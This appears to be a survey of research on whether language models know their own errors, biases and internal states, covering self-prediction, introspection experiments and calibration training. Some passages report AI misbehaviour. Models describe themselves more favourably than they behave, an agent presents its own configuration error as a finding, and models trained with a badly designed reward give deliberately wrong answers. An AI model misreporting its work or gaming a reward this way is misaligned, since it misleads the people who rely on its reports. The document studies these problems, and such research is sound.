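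Log-odds can exaggerate a gap, because moving from 99% sure of "yes" to 99.9999% sure adds about 9 to the log-odds without changing the decision. But the instruction also led the models to say "yes" to people they would otherwise have turned down. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men at first, then favoured women by nearly three times as much when told to imagine not knowing the applicant's gender. It seems to have adjusted for bias without an accurate estimate of its own.

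Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. This lets a model run the matched-question test on itself, which a person can't do. When the researchers told the models to ignore gender and race or imagine not knowing them, the models used the tool in 8% to 35% of cases. But GPT-4.1 left "he" or "she" in 18% to 33% of the questions it sent, and Qwen did so in 65% to 78%, so the copy could still tell the person's gender.

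#### Predicting rates of biased behaviour

The nine tests that Blandfort and Pawar used to compare models' predictions with their behaviour included two of bias. One measured how often a model gave up a right answer when the user objected, in each of many subjects. The other measured how far decisions about people depended on their demographic group. The correlations between prediction and behaviour were:

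| Source of the prediction | Giving in to the user | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| The model, about itself, after reading the exact questions | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| The model, about capable AI in general, after reading the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Given only a description, the models were essentially unable to predict where these biases were strongest. The demographic result is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because models differed much more on that test than in which subjects they found hard. Each model therefore had a lot of distinctive behavior to predict, but its predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about AI in general.

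The models also predicted better behavior from themselves than from AI in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the rate they predicted for themselves was on average 15 percentage points lower. The gap fell to 9 points when they read the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated.

An individual model might really behave better than AI in general, but models can't do so on average. Their more favorable descriptions of themselves are therefore good evidence that the models as a group have a blind spot, but they don't show which models have it. The main doubt is that the models may have taken "capable AI agents in general" to mean less well-behaved systems rather than systems like themselves.

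*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday tasks. When 14 models described their own habits, they said in 96% of responses that they openly admit their mistakes when correcting them, but in practice they did so 23% of the time. They also said in every response that they qualify their conclusions, but they did so 31% of the time. The models seem to have described how a good assistant should behave.

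### Leniency towards oneself

A model may also be less critical of its own work than of the same work from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models that don't reason in writing before they answer. Tsui planted an error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and checked whether the model then reached the right answer.

The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own reply. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, which shows that the models could correct many of the errors.

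This might be due more to the flow of conversation than to leniency. A correction is a natural reply to a user's false statement, but a model that has just written a complete answer usually stops. Tsui found hardly any examples of self-correction in the data used to train ordinary chat models, but many in data produced by models that reason before answering. Current models that reason at length probably have a much smaller blind spot.

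The planted errors were also not the models' own mistakes. In a separate check, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of these errors. Most real mistakes apparently go uncorrected because the model can't detect what is wrong with them, even when they are attributed to someone else.

Models can also miss their own mistakes in longer pieces of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the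 missing answers as a key finding about those models instead of noticing its mistake.

A model can overrate its own work without favouring itself. In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. A model that doesn't notice clutter will make cluttered charts and rate anyone's cluttered charts highly. To detect favouritism, a researcher needs a second judge about as capable as the first that didn't make the chart. If both judges prefer the cluttered chart, the problem is their taste or ability.

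*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) made this kind of comparison with 11 models. On a set of maths problems, average self-preference fell by almost 99% once the study controlled for how well the judge could evaluate the answers. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, most models still favoured their own answers. Self-preference seems to be real, but studies without such a control can greatly exaggerate it.

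Self-preference also seems to depend on the task. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five leading models propose changes to AI training programs and predict how much each change would improve the results. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about each other's (the difference was only 0.01 standard deviations). These predictions had a definite right answer, unlike judgements about which chart is better. The study of 20 AI judges likewise found that self-preference was most widespread in open-ended writing, where a model can most easily mistake its own style for quality.

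## Checking that the knowledge is about the model itself

A model can correctly predict its own errors without using any information specific to itself. It may be relying on signs that a question is hard for anyone, or on what people have written about AI in general. To rule this out, a researcher has to check whether the model can report something about its errors that an outsider couldn't have worked out.

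Philosophers call such knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing whether you are hungry without having to observe your own behaviour. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, describe a case without privileged access. A researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

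One test of self-knowledge used temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. They also judged the temperature behind their own sentences no more accurately than other models did. But software applies the temperature after the model has computed its word probabilities, so the model has little information about the setting beyond the words already chosen. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether models can sense their own errors.

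### An outsider that sees only the question

The easiest check is to train a simple classifier to predict the model's errors from the question text alone. If the classifier predicts them as well as the model does, the model's predictions don't show that it has privileged access to information about itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel made this kind of comparison in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, using an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, a model read short statements about people's conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers labelled each statement high or low according to one feature of the model's activations. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new statements. It did better than chance, which looked like evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

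Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. These classifiers matched or beat the model, so the model could have been sorting the statements by their content. The researchers also tried labels based on an arbitrary feature of the activations, unrelated to what the statements meant. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

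The same problem appeared in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. A prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome, contradicting the model's knowledge that it is Paris. The model then had to say which of three levels its belief in Paris fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. These results show that models can pass both tests without privileged access, but they don't prove that models lack it.

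### An outsider trained on the model's record

A tougher comparison is with another capable model that has been trained on the first one's past behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in the experiment that started much of the current debate. It asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as the second character they would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

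GPT-4o was right only 33% of the time at first, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same examples. They tested both models on types of task that were not in the training data.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
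|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't simply be due to one model being more capable. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples. Llama also became much better at predicting how likely it was to give each answer, although its training examples showed only its most likely answer.

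Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by internally working out what they would answer and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. But anyone with access to Llama can give it the original question and look at the second character, which takes no more computation than asking for a prediction. On a literal reading of the definition based on computation, then, predicting the second character isn't introspection, although Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged access.

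The advantage disappeared in the test that comes closest to measuring whether a model knows its own bias. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), several models predicted whether their own and each other's answers would be correct, both with and without fine-tuning. Here too, models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. The models in Binder's study had to predict what they would say, which they could in principle simulate. Simulating an answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct, because that also depends on the world.

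#### How similar the outsider is

A model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection to Binder's experiment in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, and looked for pairs of models that were nearly identical. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

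The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence it gave the higher probability. They also asked it which was better English. If a model can access its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The match was weak in every case, with correlations of at most 0.25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model or another model of the same family. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave similar results.

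The study also used a regression to remove the effect of similarity between models, and again found no special advantage for the model itself. This result is less convincing because the regression would hide even perfect introspection. If a model reported its own probabilities perfectly, its reports would match another model's probabilities exactly as closely as the two models resembled each other. The direct comparison with models of the same family is better evidence because those models had measurably different probabilities.

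The grammar study doesn't refute Binder's result, because its models weren't fine-tuned to report on themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before such training. But Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so the objection stands until someone repeats the experiment with an outside predictor that is nearly identical to the model it predicts.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour in other cases. When models from other families gave the same answer, their explanations helped less, even if those models were stronger. This could be because the model has privileged access to itself, or because models from one family think about problems in similar ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models predict themselves better because the predictor and the model it predicts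 have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

### Questions on which models differ

As with question types, private knowledge is hard to detect when models mostly make the same mistakes. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the model's activations after it read the question but before it answered. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question. The main experiments used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

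On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. On the factual questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations were better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In maths, they still gave no advantage. This makes sense if the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem, while remembering a fact depends on what a particular model learned in training.

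The factual advantage was small, about 5% of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. In a version of the experiment that added a larger Qwen model, the published figures imply that even the three original models' own probes averaged AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The selection also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because signs in Gemma's activations that Gemma will fail normally suggest that Llama will fail too, but on these questions they are always misleading.

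The experiment is still some of the best evidence that a model's activations contain private information about its errors. But the researchers used probes to read that information, and a model may be unable to report it.

### Changing the model

A researcher can also change how a model behaves and see whether its description of itself changes too. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning changed many of the model's answers but included no questions about its behaviour. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

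A model reciting a fixed description of itself would have kept predicting its old answers, so this result is evidence against memorisation. So is GPT-4o's ability to report the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into it. The first result is weaker evidence that the model knows something an outsider couldn't learn from the 1,000 new answers, because the researchers didn't test whether another model could predict the change from those answers.

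### Two games that need no self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking models about themselves because they are trained on so much human writing about inner life that they can produce convincing introspection from memory. Animals can't describe their thoughts, so researchers who study their metacognition often let them skip a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman adapted this method into two games for language models.

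#### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. It first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that knows its own limits should answer the questions it can and pass the rest to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could compare its choices with whether it knew the answers.

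The questions covered hard science problems and obscure facts, and both sets came in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the influence of others. He removed the influence of surface cues that might make a question look difficult, such as its topic, its length and how hard people had rated it. Where possible, he also removed the influence of the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

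Even after accounting for these cues, many models were more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong. The effect was weak, with partial correlations of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. At 0.3, whether a model had got a question right would explain only about 9% of the variation in its choices that the cues left unexplained.

That figure may understate how well the models detect their own uncertainty, because a model can be confident and still be wrong. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' choices with their original uncertainty, measured by how widely they had spread probability over the multiple-choice options. On this measure, the best model's partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

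Surface cues often influenced the choices as much as the models' own uncertainty did, sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted a model's choices were misleading in this way. Habits from training also skewed the choices. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, and some models were reluctant to pass even when the teammate had a perfect record.

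As a result, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The game is good evidence that models act on some sense of which questions they will get wrong. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because Ackerman did not control for whether other models got each question right. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a model could be detecting difficulty that none of the listed cues capture but any other model would also detect.

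#### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The researcher gives it a question it has answered before, tells it that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing it the original. To follow the instruction, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that answer.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is worded differently. To measure this, Ackerman told models that their response had been lost and asked them to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told instead that they had been wrong, but even the best showed only about half the increase that perfect self-prediction would have produced.

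A model could also change its answer by picking an option at random or choosing an implausible one. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, shows that this doesn't explain the results well. Four of the models, when they changed their answer, picked the option they had originally ranked second 44% to 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three. Some models may have succeeded by making their choices noisier. In the final study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that no alternative explanation could account for.

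The models also changed their answers more often when they had originally been unsure, which Ackerman finds unlike people. Someone who is sure what they said before should find it easy to say something else.

Newer models generally did better in both games. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, so current models may well be better still. But progress in these games may not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear difference between leading and smaller models in how well they predicted their own rates of behaviour, though the data couldn't rule out a small advantage for the leading models.

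### Planting a concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a more direct way to change a model's internal state. He injected "thoughts" into models and tested whether they could detect them (*New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). He first found the pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread. He then told the model that a thought may or may not have been planted in its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

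The prompt doesn't reveal which trials contain a planted concept, so an outsider couldn't identify them from the question or the model's record. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the concept about 20% of the time and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Later work found similar effects in open models. Rivera and Africa (2026) lightly fine-tuned one of these models and raised its detection rate to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

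A model might report a planted thought only because disturbing its activations makes it more likely to say "yes". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested this in two large open models. Planting a concept at some layers made them say "yes" more often in general, but at other layers it specifically affected their answers about planted thoughts.

Even so, the models seemed to notice that something had happened without knowing what. When they named the right concept, it was probably because planting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it. Their wrong guesses had no connection to the planted concept, and the most common one was "apple". The study compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people invent reasons for their behaviour after the fact.

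#### Introspection or anomaly detection

Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting a planted concept counts as introspection. They require an introspective report to depend on something inside the model that isn't available from the input (privileged access), and to come from a representation of the model's own state. A report of a planted concept meets the first condition but may not meet the second. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain internal numbers get unusually large. The rule would often be right, but nothing in it represents the model's state as its own.

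They also tested whether models can tell a planted concept from an odd prompt. In the "gaslight" trials, they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could detect planted concepts in the original test, but they often reported one in the gaslight trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual.

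This is a good reason not to treat detection as proof that models monitor their own activations, but it doesn't show that they can't. A strange prompt also changes a model's internal state, and a model could monitor that state without knowing what changed it, much as a person can feel ill without knowing whether the cause is food or a virus. Singh and colleagues accept this point, and add that passing their test wouldn't prove that a model introspects either. They also couldn't run the test on the Claude models from the original experiment.

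Later work has narrowed the disagreement without settling it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a Qwen model's output probabilities, but left open whether those signs would distinguish planted concepts from odd prompts. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals from their own processing. The parts of the model that detect anomalies also helped produce these reports, so anomaly detection may be one component of a broader ability. The study makes no claim about whether models have privileged access without such training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concluded that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable.

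### When privileged access matters

A law firm that wants to know where a model makes mistakes doesn't need the model to introspect. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model's statement that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If the model learned this from many examples of negative feedback, another model could have learned it from the same examples, so the statement isn't introspective. It is still just as useful to someone deciding whether to give the model a calculator.

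Another model may be better at predicting a model's behaviour from its record than the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict the rest. The models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with those of other models.

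Blandfort and Pawar suggest that introspection might not help a model learn its general tendencies, because its activations during one conversation don't contain information such as how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Those activations could still contain its doubt about the answer it is working on. If this is right, models will have to learn most of their biases and weak question types from records, and privileged access will matter mainly for single answers.

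Self-knowledge matters most for errors that no record predicts. Suppose a model reads contracts almost perfectly, but in one contract it mixes up two companies with similar names. The question looks easy, the model's record is excellent, and other models get it right, so an outsider would expect a correct answer. Only something in the model's own processing could give a warning before anyone checks the contract.

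A researcher could test for this by collecting questions that the model is likely to get right, according to a good outside predictor, and comparing the model's confidence on the few it gets wrong with its confidence on the rest. The predictor should have access to the question, the model's record and other models' results. If the model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong, its confidence gives users information that the predictor can't, even if nobody can tell whether that confidence came from introspection or from a general sense that something was wrong.

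## Teaching a model where it goes wrong

Most of the tests so far used models as released, but a developer can also try to improve a model's knowledge of its errors. The developer can fine-tune the model (train it further) to predict its own accuracy, or reward it for calibrated confidence while it learns to solve problems. The developer can also use a probe to estimate the chance of an error from the model's activations, or give the model a written record of its past results. All four methods need questions with known answers.

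### Fine-tuning a model to predict its accuracy

Much of the later work builds on an Anthropic experiment described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model answer many trivia questions 30 times each. If it got a question right 20 times, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then gave the model an extra output that produces a probability instead of a word, and trained it to predict the labels from the question alone.

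The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned to separate the trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories, and its estimates of its chance of answering correctly were often much too low on new tasks. Training on four kinds of task raised the score for stories to 0.85. The score for maths word problems, which were not among the four, rose from 0.62 to 0.75, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on them.

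Yax and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to look more closely at what this kind of training teaches. They used multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. The training target was a model's accuracy on each question, measured as the probability it gave to the correct option.

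No topic appeared in both the training set and the test set. For example, a model trained on physics and law had to predict its accuracy in history and philosophy, and one trained on surgery had to predict its accuracy in ophthalmology. In arithmetic, the training and test topics were much more similar. The training topics included easy addition and harder multiplication, and the test topic was easy multiplication.

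Before training, the percentages the models stated had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. Training may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also changed how they measured confidence. They asked the untrained models to write a percentage, but used a probe on the trained models' activations. Using a probe on the untrained models might have produced part of the improvement. The fine-tuned versions also lost the ability to answer questions, so a developer would have to run one alongside the original model.

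### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or output consistency more closely depended on the test. On the four-option arithmetic test, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On the medical test, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

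In most of the models Yax and colleagues studied, confidence followed accuracy on questions that resembled the training questions and consistency on questions that didn't. When models trained on arithmetic were given medical questions, for example, their confidence switched to following consistency. During training, confidence followed consistency first and accuracy later, and the link to accuracy mostly didn't carry over to new topics.

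The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model has almost finished computing the probability of each option, so it may have simply measured how spread out those probabilities were. To test this, the researchers retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and the close match with accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency on the medical and academic questions.

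For a question with *M* options, to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the formula for consistency is:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ)

*H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model gives all the probability to one option.

Suppose a model chooses among ten options, putting 97% on a wrong one and spreading the remaining 3% evenly over the other nine. Using natural logarithms, the 97% adds 0.030 to the entropy and the other nine options add 0.171, so *H* is 0.201. Dividing *H* by log 10, which is 2.303, gives 0.087, and subtracting that from 1 gives a consistency of 0.91. If the model's confidence equaled its consistency, it would be 91% confident on a question that it gets right about once in 300 attempts.

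Consistency isn't the probability that the model is right. A model split equally between two of the ten options has a consistency of 0.70 but will be right at most half the time.

Anyone who can see the option probabilities can calculate consistency without training anything. On topics far from the training data, this calculation would probably provide much of what the fine-tuned models learned. The training looks most worthwhile for the types of question it covers.

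### Asking a model whether it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains models on its pairs of direct and "do you know" questions, and the models can still answer after training. In an example from Cognizant AI Lab's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026), a model names New York as the capital of the United States and also answers that it knows the capital.

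The score works like d′, but compares how often the model says "yes" about questions it gets right with how often it says "yes" about questions it gets wrong. A score of zero means the model's "yes" or "no" gives no information about whether it gets a question right. The shares below are calculated from the study's published figures for trivia questions.

| Model | Says "yes" when right | Says "yes" when wrong | Score |
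|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Gemini's yes or no matched the outcome 91% of the time, the highest rate of any model in the study, but mainly because it nearly always output "yes" and its answers were nearly always right.

Ordinary training adjusts a model through a single piece of text, so it has trouble with paired questions, whose answers are in different conversations. The study instead made many copies of the model with small random changes, scored each copy on the pairs, and moved the model towards the copies that did best. A copy earned two points for a right answer it claimed to know, none for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and one for saying it didn't know, whether its answer was right or wrong. It therefore could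 not gain by failing on purpose.

The five small open models in the study scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 after it. The improvement carried over to a prompt, never used in training, that let the model reply "I don't know". With that prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's choice to answer or decline matched whether it knew the answer in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

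In another test, a smaller Qwen model first learned facts about invented events and then went through the paired training on real trivia. Its score on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Ordinary text can't have taught it which invented facts people tend to know, so it had probably learned to use some signal of its own. That signal could still be how consistent its answers are, because the model is likely to give scattered answers about a fact it has only half learned.

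The table isn't good evidence that a small Qwen model is better than Claude at identifying which questions it gets wrong. The score doesn't correct for accuracy, and the trained Qwen model got 51% of the questions right while Claude got 93%. Claude also wasn't trained on the task.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason. They often give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

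Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence after each answer and subtracted its Brier score from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating *p*, which gives an average of *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

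They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of the paragraphs. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two ways of adding a confidence estimate afterwards. The new tasks were six other sets of questions, including trivia, maths and science.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, familiar task | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, familiar task | AUROC, new tasks |
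|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Second model fine-tuned to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after training with the new reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely lowered accuracy, which was 62% on the familiar task compared with 63% after ordinary training. This is one of the few direct comparisons of several methods on the same questions, and the new reward did best on all four measures in the table. But the comparison used one fairly small model and was run by the researchers who designed the winning method. A calibration error of 0.21 on new tasks is also still large. On the familiar task, the probability that the model gave to its own answer was badly calibrated, but its AUROC of 0.72 was slightly better than that of the trained confidence.

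#### Getting the reward wrong

Small changes to the reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the developer doubles the penalty for bad calibration. If the model's best attempt has probability *p* of being correct, its highest average reward for that attempt is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model can earn zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer earns more than its best attempt.

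Tan, Lin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the doubled penalty (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). On questions with missing sources, its accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for right answers. On one set of maths problems, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes wrote "Unknown" and gave 0% confidence.

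The researchers also worked out which rewards give a model no reason to do this, and the original formula is one of them. In most of their experiments, these rewards left accuracy roughly unchanged. But one still lowered accuracy on the easy part of the same maths set from 53% to 33%, so a developer should check accuracy even when the mathematics looks right.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because the model doesn't try enough different confidence levels. If it nearly always gives 95%, it rarely learns that 60% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first fine-tunes the model to use a wider range. This improved calibration and discrimination with five reward methods without reducing accuracy. Damani's group also tried a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning on maths, but it improved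 calibration while lowering accuracy on other subjects.

#### Rewards based on consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state confidence that matches how well its sampled answers agree, which they call faithful calibration. Their training gives extra weight to good attempts where the model also correctly judged how faithful its confidence was, which improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Faithful confidence shows users how settled the model's view is, but it would be close to certainty in the ten-option example, so the researchers also included accuracy and ordinary calibration in the reward.

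*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead tries to make consistency a better sign of whether a model is right. Its reward encourages right answers to the same question to agree and wrong ones to differ. If this works, the model gives varied answers where it used to repeat one mistake, and anyone who samples it several times can tell that it is unsure. As with the other rewards, the developer has to know the right answers during training.

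### Reading a warning from the activations

A probe can be trained on a model's activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong, without changing the model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the models read a question but before they wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia predicted which questions the models would get right, including in other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

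The probe in the comparison by Damani and colleagues may have performed poorly because it read only the network's last layer, not because probing is a weak method. Researchers often find a better signal by trying several layers.

Long reasoning makes it harder for a probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, because much of what decides the answer hasn't happened yet when the model finishes reading the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested this with an open OpenAI model set to reason at length. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, had an AUROC of 0.64, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.76. The activations still contained the information, but in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

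The person running a probe sees its warning, but the model can't use that warning unless someone puts it in the prompt or trains the model to report it. Customers can't build a probe for a model whose activations the company keeps private.

### Giving the model its record

*Generalized Correctness Models* tested a simple way to use a record of a model's marked answers to predict whether a new answer was right. For each new question, software found the five most similar past questions and added them to the predicting model's prompt, along with the recorded answers and whether they were right. The prompt also included the new answer.

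With these examples, Qwen3-32B became better at predicting which of Gemma 3 27B's answers were right. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.80, and its calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.12. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve, so a model apparently needs a minimum level of ability to learn from a handful of past results. Models showed no general advantage in predicting themselves, so a capable model would probably benefit about as much from examples of its own past results.

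Training on the record worked better for the small model, Qwen3-8B. It predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.84 after training on its own past results, and 0.87 after training on the results of eight models, including itself. The other models' mistakes apparently helped it learn about its own, probably because the models share so many mistakes. The trained predictor was also about 20 times faster than adding examples to the prompt.

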